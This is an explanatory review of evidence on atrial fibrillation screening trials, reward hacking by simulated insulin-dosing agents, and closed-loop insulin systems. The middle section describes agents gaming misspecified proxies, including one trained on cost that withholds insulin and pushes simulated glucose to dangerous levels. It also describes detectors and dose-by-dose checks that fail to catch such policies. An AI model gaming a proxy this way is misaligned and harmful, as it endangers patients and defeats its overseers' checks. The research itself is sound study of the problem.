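STROKESTOP is the only one of these trials with a positive result on patient outcomes. Its researchers invited half of the 75- and 76-year-olds in two Swedish regions to record their own heart rhythm at home. After 6.9 years, 31.9% of the invited group and 33.0% of the rest had died, had a stroke or embolism, or been hospitalized for bleeding. This 4% relative reduction was barely significant (p = 0.045). The combined endpoint is useful because it includes the harm from anticoagulants as well as the benefit, but it also includes deaths from every cause, most of which AF screening could not have prevented.

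Only about half of the people invited to screening in STROKESTOP took part, which diluted any effect. Diederichsen and colleagues point out that the results looked better when researchers counted only those who followed the protocol. This is weak evidence for screening, because people who accept an invitation tend to be healthier than people who ignore it.

GUARD-AF could have shown whether monitoring prevents strokes. Its researchers planned to enroll 52,000 people aged 70 or older, but the COVID-19 pandemic stopped recruitment at less than a quarter of that, and the median follow-up was only 15 months. In AMALFI, researchers mailed heart-monitoring patches to patients of British general practices. After two and a half years, the patch group had spent an average of about two more weeks on anticoagulants than the control group, which was too little extra treatment to have much effect on the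 number of strokes.

EQUAL is the most relevant to consumer devices. According to the American College of Cardiology's *EQUAL* (2026), participants had a median age of 75 and an elevated risk of stroke. Those in the watch group wore an Apple Watch for at least 12 hours a day. The watch checked for an irregular pulse and could send a notification. epocrates' *Smartwatch boosts atrial fibrillation detection in randomized trial* (2026) adds that clinicians reviewed ECGs remotely within 24 hours. Doctors diagnosed AF in 21 people with a watch and 5 without, and several of the watch group's episodes had caused no symptoms.

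These figures count only confirmed AF. To judge how reliable the watch's notifications are, a developer would also need the number of false positives, which matters even more outside a trial. In the Apple Heart Study, ECG patches later confirmed AF in only about a third of the people who had a notification and returned a patch, partly because AF comes and goes. EQUAL's participants were old and ill enough for AF to be fairly common, so a notification would be less reliable in a typical 40-year-old.

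Watches also miss some atrial fibrillation. In *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* (Uhe, 2026), the sensitivity of two watches worn by people who had recently had a stroke depended largely on how long the episodes lasted and how long people wore the device. Whether improving detection of short episodes would help patients depends on how dangerous those episodes are.

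### Why a short episode may be less dangerous

Length bias affects AF too, because a single ECG mostly finds it in people who have it much of the time. An ECG has a one-in-two chance of catching AF in someone who has it for half of every day, but only about a 1 in 100 chance if it lasts 15 minutes a day. A loop recorder will find both, so the patients in the old warfarin trials, who were diagnosed by ECG, had much more AF than most of the people LOOP diagnosed.

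A clot also needs time to form, and a few minutes of AF may not be enough. The 2012 ASSERT study followed 2,580 people with pacemakers or implanted defibrillators, which record heart rhythm continuously. People with episodes longer than six minutes had about 2.5 times the usual risk of stroke or embolism. A later analysis found the extra risk only in people whose episodes lasted more than 24 hours. In another analysis, only 4 of the 51 people who had a stroke or embolism had been in AF during the month before it. If AF directly caused most of these strokes, it should usually have been present shortly beforehand. Short episodes may instead be partly a sign of an aging heart and damaged blood vessels, which raise the risk of stroke in other ways.

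The difference matters for treatment decisions. Doctors estimate stroke risk with the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which gives points for age, sex, high blood pressure, diabetes, heart failure, vascular disease and earlier strokes. EBSCO's *Apple to Oranges* explains that doctors typically recommend an anticoagulant if the estimated risk is at least 2% a year. In early studies of AF found in the clinic, a score of 4 corresponded to a risk of roughly 4% a year. But in recent trials, people with short, device-detected episodes and an average score of about 4 had strokes at a rate of only about 1% a year, even without an anticoagulant.

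Some of this drop reflects better treatment of blood pressure and cholesterol. Even so, a health agent that detected a ten-minute episode, calculated a score of 4 and applied the usual threshold would overestimate the person's risk several times over. It would do so even if every input were correct, because the score was developed on patients with a different form of the disease, a problem called concept shift.

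### Two trials of treating short episodes

NOAH-AFNET 6 and ARTESiA, both published in 2023, tested anticoagulants in people whose implanted heart devices had recorded short episodes of abnormal heart rhythm. Because every participant already had these episodes on record, researchers could measure the effect of treatment directly.

| | NOAH-AFNET 6 | ARTESiA |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,536 | 4,012 |
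| Average age | 78 | 77 |
| Length of episodes | At least 6 minutes | 6 minutes to 24 hours |
| Treatments compared | Edoxaban vs placebo or aspirin | Apixaban vs aspirin |
| Strokes per 1,000 people a year | 9 vs 11 | 8 vs 12 |
| Major bleeds per 1,000 people a year | 21 vs 10 | 17 vs 9 |

The NOAH-AFNET 6 stroke figures cover only ischemic strokes, the kind caused by a clot, while the ARTESiA figures cover all strokes and embolisms.

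The researchers stopped NOAH-AFNET 6 early, after a median follow-up of 21 months, because of safety concerns and because a benefit looked unlikely. In the European Society of Cardiology's *Oral anticoagulation is not effective in patients with atrial high rate episodes* (2023), an investigator said that the extra bleeding was expected but that the low stroke rate, with or without treatment, was unexpected. The investigator concluded that doctors should start an anticoagulant only after an ECG shows AF.

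In ARTESiA, which was larger and lasted longer, apixaban reduced strokes and embolisms by 37% (95% confidence interval 12% to 55%). The two trials' results are more compatible than they first appear. In 2024, William McIntyre and colleagues pooled the two trials and found that anticoagulants reduced ischemic stroke by about 32% and increased major bleeding by about 62%.

Treating 1,000 people like those in ARTESiA with apixaban instead of aspirin for a year would prevent four to five strokes or embolisms and cause about eight major bleeds. Supporters of treatment argue that a stroke is usually worse than a bleed. Apixaban roughly halved disabling and fatal strokes in the trial, and fatal bleeds were no more common than with aspirin. Many of the major bleeds were in the gut, where doctors can usually stop them.

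LOOP's questionnaire results are some reason for caution about that argument. In the usual-care group, the average quality-of-life score fell by nearly the same amount after a stroke (from 0.84 to 0.76) as after a major bleed (from 0.85 to 0.76). However, these averages probably understate the harm from strokes more than the harm from bleeds, because people who died could not fill in a questionnaire and people with severe disability may have been less able to.

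The balance of benefit and harm also varied with the patient's stroke risk. In ARTESiA, among people with a risk score above 4, apixaban prevented about 13 strokes or embolisms per 1,000 patients a year and caused about 7 major bleeds. Among people with a score below 4, it prevented about 1 stroke or embolism and caused about 3 major bleeds. People who had already had a stroke benefited most. In LOOP, by contrast, disabling and fatal strokes were 46% less common with monitoring among people without an earlier stroke, but 13% more common among people with one. ARTESiA's result deserves more weight because it tested the drug directly and the difference between LOOP's subgroups could easily be chance (p = 0.12).

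### Too little benefit or too few people

Mansour and colleagues found no consistent reduction in strokes or deaths across the nine trials they reviewed. One interpretation is that sensors find a mild form of AF that rarely causes strokes, and treating it increases bleeding. The other is that monitoring does prevent strokes, but the trials were too small to show it. EBSCO views EQUAL favorably, arguing that early detection isn't overdiagnosis if earlier treatment meaningfully reduces risk, but whether it does is disputed.

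LOOP was too small to rule out a modest benefit. In the trial, 318 people had a stroke or embolism. With that many events and three people in usual care for every one monitored, a trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 30%, but only about a 40% chance of detecting one of 20%.

The true effect is probably smaller than either. Monitoring in LOOP led to an extra 16.5% of people taking an anticoagulant. If the drug prevents 37% of their strokes, as in ARTESiA, and their risk is otherwise the same as everybody else's, strokes in the whole group would fall by about 6% (0.165 × 0.37). If the people with AF had twice the risk of the others, the fall would be about 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction, a trial with two equal groups would need about 2,800 strokes. At a risk of 1% a year, that means following 56,000 people for five years.

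The pooled evidence is consistent with an effect of this size. In 2022, McIntyre and colleagues combined four screening trials, including LOOP and STROKESTOP, and found 9% fewer strokes with screening (95% confidence interval 1% to 16%). Two later trials, GUARD-AF and AMALFI, did not find fewer strokes, but both were too small or too short to change the overall evidence much.

The second reading is probably right that some benefit exists, but the first is right about its size. If ARTESiA's rates applied to the 165 extra people per 1,000 who started an anticoagulant in LOOP, treating them for five years would prevent about four strokes and cause about six major bleeds. About 160 of the 165 would take the drug for those five years without avoiding a stroke. Most preventive drugs have similar odds, and many people accept them. But a company that reported only that its device had found 2.6 times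 as much AF would badly mislead its customers about what they stood to gain.

In the LOOP trial, doctors recommended treatment after six minutes of atrial fibrillation. An agent with a longer alert threshold would diagnose fewer people, and those people would probably be at higher risk. No large trial has compared different thresholds, so a developer choosing between six minutes, one hour and 24 hours has little direct evidence to use.

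### SINGLE-AF and younger patients

Most smartwatch owners are younger than the people in these trials. The American College of Cardiology's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025) suggests that screening might help people aged 65 to 74 most. They bleed less on anticoagulants than older people do and would lose more years of healthy life to a disabling stroke.

SINGLE-AF, a South Korean trial reported in August 2026, studied even younger patients. According to the European Society of Cardiology (2026), it enrolled 1,803 people with AF and an intermediate risk of stroke, meaning a score of 1 for men or 2 for women. Half took a DOAC and half took no anticoagulant. Within two years, 0.5% of the treated group and 1.5% of the untreated group had a stroke, an embolism or a major bleed, or died of cardiovascular disease. Most of the difference was in ischemic strokes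 (0.1% with treatment, 1.1% without). Major bleeding was no more common with treatment (0.3%) than without (0.5%).

The result is encouraging but uncertain. The percentages imply only about 18 events in the whole trial, and the confidence interval for the reduction runs from 6% to 90%. According to epocrates, the investigators cautioned that the small number of events limits the precision of their estimates. The fall of about 90% in ischemic strokes is also much larger than the fall in warfarin's trials, so the real benefit is probably smaller. Patients and doctors knew who was taking the drug, which could have affected how readily they investigated minor symptoms.

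Isabelle Van Gelder, a cardiologist who discussed the trial at the congress where its investigators presented it, raised further doubts. According to touchCARDIO's *SINGLE-AF demonstrates DOAC therapy reduces clinical events in AF* (2026), she noted that most strokes in the untreated group were not disabling, while two people in the DOAC group had a stroke caused by bleeding. Many untreated patients also took antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin, which can cause bleeding and so may have made the DOACs look safer by comparison.

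The patients in SINGLE-AF resemble people whose AF a sensor detects in some ways, but perhaps not in the amount of AF they have, which matters most. Their average age was 60 and nearly 24% were women, according to the American College of Cardiology's *SINGLE-AF* (2026). In LOOP, the average age was 75, 47% were women and the median risk score was 4. A healthy 60-year-old with a smartwatch is closer in age and risk score to the SINGLE-AF patients than to those in LOOP. But the European Society of Cardiology defines the SINGLE-AF patients only by their AF and risk score, not by how long their episodes lasted. If doctors found most of these patients' AF on an ordinary ECG, the patients probably had much more AF than someone whose watch detects ten minutes of it at night.

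SINGLE-AF also found a lower stroke risk than the score implied. arznei-telegramm's *Vorhofflimmern*, an article in a German drug bulletin, puts intermediate risk at about 1% to 2% a year, where guidelines recommend anticoagulants only cautiously. Untreated patients in SINGLE-AF had ischemic strokes at a rate of about 0.5% a year. The rate could be even lower for people with short episodes. If so, ARTESiA's results for people with low scores suggest that the bleeds caused by treatment might outnumber the strokes it prevents. An agent should not treat SINGLE-AF as grounds for recommending anticoagulants for every episode a watch detects.

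### Official advice and the trials to come

Guideline panels have interpreted this evidence differently. The US Preventive Services Task Force concluded in 2022 that the evidence was insufficient to recommend for or against screening people aged 50 or older who have no symptoms. In TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients*, Michiel Winter, the senior investigator of EQUAL, said that the European cardiologists' guideline recommends screening from age 75, or from 65 for people with a risk factor for stroke. Neither position supports screening everyone who buys a smartwatch.

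Treatment advice has started to consider episode length. The main American guideline, published in 2023, advises against anticoagulants for device-detected episodes shorter than five minutes. Under the guideline, treatment may be reasonable for episodes between five minutes and 24 hours if the stroke-risk score is at least 3, and the support for treatment is firmer for longer episodes. A health agent could follow these rules only if its sensor measured duration reliably, which a watch may not do if it checks the pulse at intervals or is charged overnight.

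Heartline is by far the largest smartwatch trial, with 34,244 people enrolled. *The Heartline experience* describes how researchers randomly assigned Americans aged 65 or older to receive an Apple Watch or no watch, with three people given a watch for every one who was not. Both groups used an app-based heart health program. The investigators were scheduled to present the results at a cardiology conference at the end of March 2026.

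Heartline's primary endpoint is the time until a doctor diagnoses AF, according to *Does early detection of atrial fibrillation reduce the risk*, an article on the design. Cardiovascular events, deaths and hospital stays for bleeding are secondary endpoints, which the researchers track through insurance claims. Success on the primary endpoint would confirm, in a much larger group, EQUAL's finding that watches lead to more diagnoses. Only the secondary endpoints can provide evidence on whether wearers are better off.

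The British trial SAFER uses stroke as its primary endpoint. Its researchers enrolled about 82,000 people aged 70 or older and asked those in the screening group to record their heart rhythm four times a day for three weeks with a handheld device. They expect follow-up to end in 2027. If the stroke risk is 1% a year, the trial would record about 4,000 strokes over five years, enough to detect a reduction of about 9%. But three weeks of brief recordings will find far less atrial fibrillation than LOOP's implanted monitors did, and fewer extra people will start treatment, so the true reduction may well be smaller than 9%.

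## Simulation experiments with insulin-dosing agents

In a simulator, researchers define the true objective themselves, so they don't have to wait years for strokes to occur, as researchers in the anticoagulant trials did. They can train an agent on a proxy, run it for 20 simulated days and score it on both the proxy and the true objective. Insulin dosing suits this approach because glucose responds to insulin within hours and physiologists can model the response fairly well.

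### The simulated patient

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) set up the insulin-dosing task that later researchers adapted. They added a meal schedule to an open-source version of an FDA-approved model of type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the body can't make the insulin it needs. The model comes with 30 virtual patients (ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults), who need 16 to 60 units of insulin a day.

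The model tracks 13 quantities inside the body, but the agent cannot observe them directly. Every five minutes it receives a noisy glucose reading and chooses an insulin dose, using the last four hours of readings and doses. The patient eats meals of random size at random times, and the agent has to infer them from rises in glucose.

Fox and colleagues rewarded the agent for keeping the Magni risk low. This formula gives each glucose value a penalty. The penalty is the same at 70 mg/dL as at 280, and it climbs faster when glucose falls than when it rises, because low glucose can quickly become deadly. They also tried time in range as the reward, but the Magni risk led to less hypoglycemia. Their best agent that wasn't given meal announcements had a median risk of 6.5, compared with 8.9 for a PID controller, the type of program used in many commercial insulin pumps. It sets the dose from how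 far glucose is above a target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing.

Even this reward could encourage the agent to drive glucose to a dangerous extreme, because the agent lost points at every step and such an extreme ended the run early. Fox and colleagues therefore added a penalty of 100,000 points for glucose below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL. In a test on six of the virtual patients, the penalty cut catastrophic failures, in which glucose fell below 5 mg/dL, from 4.2% of runs to 0.2%.

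Every virtual patient in this simulator has diabetes, so the agent never has to decide whether someone is ill. The experiments can test proxy optimization, but they provide no evidence on overdiagnosis.

### Health as the proxy, cost as the goal

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) carried out an early systematic study of reward hacking, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on four tasks: traffic control, pandemic restrictions, an Atari game and insulin dosing. They created nine pairs of true objectives and flawed proxies, and varied the size of the agents' neural networks to find out whether more capable agents exploit flawed proxies more.

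In the insulin task, the proxy was a measure of glycemic risk, and the true objective was the expected cost of insulin and hospital visits. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit for low glucose at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. They found that larger networks lowered the risk further but used more insulin and made treatment more expensive overall. At those prices, one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units of insulin, at least 70 days' supply for any of the virtual patients, so the larger networks must have used more than 4,200 extra units for each visit they prevented.

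Pan and colleagues justify using cost as the true objective by arguing that a patient with little money may prefer the cheapest treatment to the safest one. This is reasonable, since some people ration insulin because of its price. But their calculation leaves out the long-term damage from high glucose, so it probably undervalues the larger networks' treatment. They also compared large networks with small ones, not with usual care, so their result doesn't strictly meet the definition of reward hacking that requires comparison with an ordinary baseline.

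In five of the nine pairs, the proxy led to worse true performance. In four of these, performance dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size, but in the insulin task it did not. When Pan and colleagues improved measurement in the pandemic task by increasing random testing for infection, the agent scored about the same on the proxy and slightly worse on the true objective. A better sensor may likewise not help a health agent that has the wrong objective.

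Agents hacked even proxies that had strong positive correlations with the true reward. Pan and colleagues ran each agent 30 times and compared its proxy and true rewards across the runs. The correlation was negative for only one version of the traffic task. An agent can hack a positively correlated proxy because the correlation describes how one agent's runs differ from each other. For example, a run with several large meals may be both riskier and more expensive than a run with small ones, but an agent that gives more insulin in every run can still lower the risk and raise the cost. Prentice's criterion for surrogates is stricter than correlation for the same reason.

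Pan and colleagues also built three detectors for aberrant policies. Each compared the actions an agent chose with those a smaller, trusted network would choose in the same situations. Each detector's score was how often it rated a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The scores ranged from 45% to 89%, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The team tested the detectors only on the traffic and pandemic tasks, so it is unclear whether any would detect a dangerous insulin-dosing policy.

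### Cost as the proxy, health as the goal

Laidlaw and colleagues used the same insulin task but swapped the two objectives, training the agent to reduce cost and judging it by the Magni risk. The two experiments are easy to confuse because later papers credit the task to Pan and colleagues while using the swapped version. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) is one example.

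| | Pan and colleagues | Laidlaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Glycemic risk | Cost |
| True objective | Cost | Health risk |
| Comparison | Smaller networks | A base policy that imitates a PID controller |
| Result of optimizing the proxy | Lower risk, higher cost | Lower cost, much higher risk |

In the insulin experiment by Pan and colleagues, larger networks made the patient safer and the treatment more expensive, so the result is not evidence that an insulin agent harmed its patients' health. Optimizing the proxy did endanger the patient in the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues.

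The true reward in that experiment is the negative of the total Magni risk over a run. The base policy scored −72.6 thousand, and the agent trained only on cost scored −599.0 thousand. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, a run lasts 5,760 steps, or 20 days. If the totals cover a full run, the average risk per reading was about 13 for the base policy and 104 for the agent. A glucose level of roughly 600 mg/dL corresponds to a risk of about 104, and a real person with type 1 diabetes who stayed at that level would need emergency treatment long before day 20.

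The way the task counts costs probably explains this. The prices Pan and colleagues used include hospital costs for low glucose but nothing for the damage from high glucose, so an agent that withholds insulin saves on both insulin and hospital visits.

Laidlaw and colleagues chose a proxy with a known flaw and adjusted the training settings partly to make sure reward hacking would occur. The result shows how badly an agent can perform when trained on a plausible-looking proxy, but not how often developers would make this mistake. No manufacturer is likely to train an insulin pump on cost alone, but a payer that rewards companies for lower spending on diabetes care could create a weaker version of the same incentive.

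### Limiting doses or limiting patient states

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested whether regularization, or keeping the agent close to the base policy, would prevent the harm. The agent still trains on cost, but it loses points for departing from the base policy, and the researchers set the size of the penalty.

They compared two main versions. Action regularization penalizes the agent for choosing doses that the base policy would be unlikely to choose in the patient's current state. Occupancy regularization penalizes the agent for leading the patient into combinations of state and dose that are rare under the base policy, which is the quantity their Theorem 5.1 uses. They also tested a version based only on states.

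There is no formula for calculating the occupancy penalty directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimated it with a second neural network. They ran both policies in the simulator and trained this network to tell which policy had produced a given state and dose. They penalized the agent when the network could easily identify its behavior. They then updated the agent and repeated the process.

The table shows the median of five training runs for the best version of each penalty. The last column again assumes full runs of 5,760 steps.

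| Training | True reward (thousands) | Average risk per reading |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | 12.6 |
| Cost only | −599.0 | 104.0 |
| Cost, with a penalty on actions | −73.4 | 12.7 |
| Cost, with a penalty on states | −54.7 | 9.5 |
| Cost, with a penalty on states and actions together | −47.6 | 8.3 |
| The true reward itself | −43.4 | 7.5 |

With the best occupancy penalty, the agent achieved about 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward produced, even though its reward was still based on cost. It could do this because the base policy left room for improvement, and some changes, such as avoiding severely low blood glucose, probably reduce both cost and risk.

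Laidlaw and colleagues tested action regularization with 21 combinations of penalty type and strength, and the median result was worse than the base policy in every case. Weak penalties allowed severe reward hacking, while the best of the strong ones roughly matched the base policy.

Their plots of doses and glucose levels show why. In one example, the agent's doses were close to the base policy's, only slightly more likely to be low, yet the patient's typical glucose was far outside the healthy range. A patient who needs 40 units a day, for example, would need an average of about 0.14 units at each of the agent's 288 daily decisions. If the agent gave 10% less each time, no dose would be short by more than a few hundredths of a unit, but the patient would miss 4 units a day.

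Insulin also acts with a delay and keeps acting for some time. *An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Gu, 2024) accounts for both effects in its model. Each small shortfall therefore affects later readings, and the next decision starts from a slightly worse state. Action regularization does not account for this drift because it compares the agent's action with the base policy's in the patient's current state, however bad it is. If glucose has reached 400 mg/dL, the agent only has to choose a dose that the base policy might choose at 400. The base policy may be a poor guide at that level because it learned from a controller that probably kept glucose well below 400 most of the time.

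Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that this weakness is general. For almost any way of measuring and scaling the difference between two policies' actions, there is a case in which the penalized agent appears to improve while the true reward falls. This happens because a rare mistake matters a great deal if its effects last. Suppose the base policy makes a harmful, irreversible choice once in 100,000 decisions and the agent makes one once in 2,000. Over 5,760 decisions, the chance of harm is about 6% with the base policy and 94% with the agent. A reviewer who checked 1,000 of the agent's decisions would probably find nothing wrong.

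A doctor who approves each of the agent's doses, or a pump that caps their size, checks doses one at a time and could let through a long series of slightly low ones. A limit on how long glucose may stay above 250 mg/dL would catch the problem within hours, even if every dose looked reasonable.

Limiting states is also difficult because the results depend heavily on the strength of the penalty. Of the seven strengths that Laidlaw and colleagues tried for the best type of penalty, only three beat the base policy. The weakest scored −164.0 thousand and the strongest −113.3 thousand, with results that varied widely between training runs. Liu and colleagues note that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best strength by checking the true reward, which a developer usually can't do. A developer who knows the correlation between the proxy and the true reward can get a suggested strength from Theorem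 5.1. With a correlation of 0.9, that strength would be close to one that scored −50.9 thousand, so a good estimate of the correlation might have been enough to choose a good strength.

The base policy must also be reasonably good because, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, staying close to a poor one limits how well the agent can do. Hatgis-Kessell's group and Liu's group have since tested other remedies in the same simulator. The penalty can cover only states that appear in the agent's data. High glucose is easy to cover because the sensor measures it directly, but a similar limit on a watch's readings would not prevent bleeding from an anticoagulant.

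### Rare failures that average scores miss

An agent can also be dangerous when its developers train it on the right objective. Fox and colleagues trained on health risk from the start, but their networks' performance still rose and fell sharply during training. When they used the last network from each training run, almost half of the ten-day test runs ended in catastrophic failure. When they chose the network with the lowest average risk in a ten-day check, nearly a fifth still did, because the low average had concealed occasional disasters. They reduced the rate to 0.07% by first discarding every network that had let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL during the check.

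Smaller and shorter tests also missed failures. One version of the agent failed catastrophically in 20 of 9,000 runs, or 0.22%. In a smaller test with more than 12 years of simulated data, it didn't fail once. Shortening the runs from ten days to three reduced the number of failures observed from 20 to 5.

These rates probably overstate the danger to real patients. People with diabetes learn to eat something sweet when their glucose drops, which is why Fox and colleagues consider such failures manageable, but the virtual patients never do this. Even so, a rate of 0.22% per ten days would mean that about 8% of users had a failure each year. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a developer would need about 37 patient-years of data at that rate, or about 117 at a rate of 0.07%. The main trial of the twiist system covered about 77 patient-years.

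## Devices and programs that act on glucose sensors in patients

Closed-loop (or automated) insulin delivery is the longest-running case of software that changes a treatment based on biosensor data without a person approving each change. The FDA approved the first such system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in 2016. Researchers have since tested closed loops in dozens of randomized trials, so the evidence on them reflects real life much more closely than the experiments with simulated insulin agents do.

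### How the loop works

Too much or too little insulin quickly endangers a person with type 1 diabetes. Too large a dose can lower glucose enough within an hour or two to cause a seizure. Without any insulin, acids build up in the blood within hours, a condition called ketoacidosis that can be fatal.

The sensor in a closed loop measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags a few minutes behind glucose in the blood. The program uses recent readings to predict where glucose is heading and adjusts the pump to match. Control-IQ, the program in Tandem's pumps, predicts 30 minutes ahead and in its standard mode follows these rules:

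| Predicted glucose (mg/dL) | Action |
|---|---|
| Above 180 | Raise the background flow, and give a correction dose if needed |
| 160 to 180 | Raise the background flow |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keep the flow the user's doctor has set |
| 70 to 112.5 | Lower the flow |
| Below 70 | Stop the flow |

The program also estimates how much insulin from earlier doses has yet to act. Someone with a glucose level of 220 mg/dL and three units still working may need no more insulin, and another dose could cause hypoglycemia later. Fixed limits on dosing also apply, whatever glucose level the program predicts. Control-IQ gives only 60% of the correction dose its formula calculates, up to a maximum of 6 units, and at most once an hour.

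Most of these systems are called hybrids because users still announce their meals. Injected insulin takes about an hour to reach its full effect and food raises glucose faster than that, so a program that waits for glucose to rise will always deliver insulin too late.

If the sensor signal is lost for more than about 20 minutes, Control-IQ returns to the preset insulin rate and the user takes over. This handover has risks. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, a narrative review, describes a trial in 26 adults on dialysis in which the only severe episode of low blood sugar during the closed-loop period happened while the algorithm was not running.

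Developers can also make a program more cautious. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* tested a less aggressive version of an earlier algorithm by the same team in 36 adults. Their time in range was still 69%, compared with 61% when they used a pump and sensor without automation, and their time below 70 mg/dL was 1.6% instead of 3.5%.

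### What the trials measured

In 2019, Sue Brown and colleagues reported one of the main trials of Control-IQ, which randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes to the closed loop or to a pump and sensor without it. Over six months, time in range rose from 61% to 71% with the closed loop and stayed at 59% in the other group. Compared with that group, closed-loop users ended with HbA1c 0.33 percentage points lower and spent about 13 fewer minutes a day below 70 mg/dL. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycemia, meaning a low that requires another person's help.

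*Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Patients* (Fan, Deng and colleagues) pooled 65 trials with 3,623 participants and found that closed loops raised time in range by 11.7 percentage points, or almost three hours a day. *Efficacy of automated insulin delivery systems in people with type 1 diabetes* (Stahl-Pehe, Shokri-Mashhadi and colleagues, 2025) estimated a gain of 24 points for the more advanced systems, about twice as large. But that estimate is relative to a pump without a sensor, a comparison that only 5 of its 46 trials made directly. Part of the larger gain therefore probably comes from having a sensor, and the 11.7-point figure is the better guide to what automation adds.

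There are reasons to discount both figures somewhat. Of the trials that Stahl-Pehe and colleagues reviewed, 31 had fewer than 100 participants and most had some industry support. The reviewers also found signs that small trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished, and they rated the evidence on HbA1c and time below range as very uncertain. Even so, publication bias would have to be extreme to account for a difference of three hours a day.

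Severe hypoglycemia is a patient outcome, but it is too rare for most trials to compare between groups. In *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, 129 people used a closed loop for six months, and the reported rate of 1.82 severe episodes per 100 patient-years is about one episode among them. The trial found large improvements in markers. Among people whose HbA1c started above 8%, it fell by 0.7 points more with the closed loop than with injections.

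Patient registries are large enough to count rare events, though they lack random assignment. In 2025, Beate Karges and colleagues compared about 14,000 young people with type 1 diabetes in four European countries, roughly half of them on closed loops. The closed-loop users had fewer hypoglycemic comas but nearly twice the rate of ketoacidosis (1.74 against 0.96 per 100 patient-years). Families who choose a closed loop may differ from those who don't, so the devices may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, the difference would barely change a program's time-in-range score, because ketoacidosis takes up so few hours of a user's year.

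Closed loops also seem to improve how people feel. According to The Hospitalist, a meta-analysis of randomized trials found slightly less distress about diabetes and a clearer reduction in fear of hypoglycemia. Participants knew which treatment they had, so some of the improvement may reflect enthusiasm for a new device.

### Time in range as a surrogate

The case for time in range depends heavily on the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT), which did not measure it. The trial, published in 1993, randomly assigned 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes to intensive or conventional insulin treatment for an average of 6.5 years. HbA1c was about 7% in the intensive group and 9% in the conventional group. Among people whose eyes were healthy at the start, intensive treatment reduced the risk of retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness, by 76%. Intensive treatment also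 tripled severe hypoglycemia.

The DCCT's researchers did not have continuous sensors, only HbA1c tests and occasional days of finger-prick readings. Lobo and colleagues later reconstructed continuous glucose traces from the trial's data. *Can continuous glucose monitoring-derived glycemic variability predict retinal neurodegeneration earlier than HbA1c* reports that they found less progression of retinopathy in people with more time in range, an association about as strong as the one for HbA1c. This is reassuring, but the reconstructed traces can't contain more information than the records used to make them.

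Most studies with real sensors have been cross-sectional. Stimson, Crane and colleagues (2025), in *CGM‐derived average glucose is more strongly associated with microvascular complications than HbA1c*, compared 14-day sensor records with eye and kidney damage in 2,721 adults with type 1 diabetes. Average sensor glucose was more strongly associated with the damage than HbA1c was. But the damage built up over years, so two weeks of readings are only a proxy for the earlier glucose exposure. *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices* cites several studies that link low time in range to complications in type 2 diabetes, but cautions that not all studies agree.

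A rough estimate of how much closed loops might slow retinopathy has to be based on HbA1c. In the DCCT, a 10% lower HbA1c (7.2% instead of 8%, for example) was associated with about 40% less progression of retinopathy. Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues (2025), in *Glycaemic control and variability with different commercially available hybrid closed loop systems*, cite a pooled HbA1c reduction of 0.35 percentage points with closed loops. For someone starting at 7.7%, that is a relative fall of 4.5%, which would imply about a fifth less progression. No trial has confirmed this. The longest of the 37 trials in their review lasted two years, which is short for diabetic eye disease.

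Time in range also does not measure how far glucose strays outside the range. An hour at 190 mg/dL counts the same as an hour at 400, and a reading of 65 counts the same as one of 40. Suppose a controller eliminated an hour a day at 190 but added 15 minutes at 45. Time in range would rise by three percentage points, but the patient would be in more danger. Doctors therefore set separate limits, such as less than 4% of the day below 70 mg/dL and less than 5% above 250. In the trials that Di Molfetta and colleagues pooled, adults on closed loops spent 2.0% of the day below 70, so their time in range did not come with frequent lows.

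### When the device is wrong

The sensor's readings determine both the dose and the score. If the sensor reads 30 mg/dL too high, the controller will hold true glucose 30 mg/dL too low while the app shows an excellent score for the day. HbA1c is a useful check because a laboratory measures it from blood.

In November 2025, Abbott (2025) warned US customers that some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low glucose readings. The fault came from one production line and affected about 3 million sensors in the United States, around half of which had already expired or been used. Abbott had received 736 reports worldwide of severe adverse events potentially associated with the fault, 57 of them in the US, and seven reports of deaths, none in the US. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 reported serious injuries and seven deaths as of January 7, 2026. The agency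 put the recall in its most serious class.

According to the FDA, a false low reading can harm people who dose themselves by leading them to eat sugar they don't need or skip insulin they do need. A closed-loop program can withhold insulin without any action by the patient. If true glucose is 240 mg/dL and the sensor reads 65, the program stops the insulin. Glucose then rises, but no high-glucose alarm sounds because the reading never gets high. ReachMD's *Abbott Glucose Sensor Recall* (2025) lists withheld insulin and missed high glucose among the dangers. The official counts don't separate closed-loop users from other people, so they can't show whether automation made the fault more or less harmful. Abbott told all users to check with a blood glucose meter whenever a reading did not match their symptoms, but this only works if they notice symptoms.

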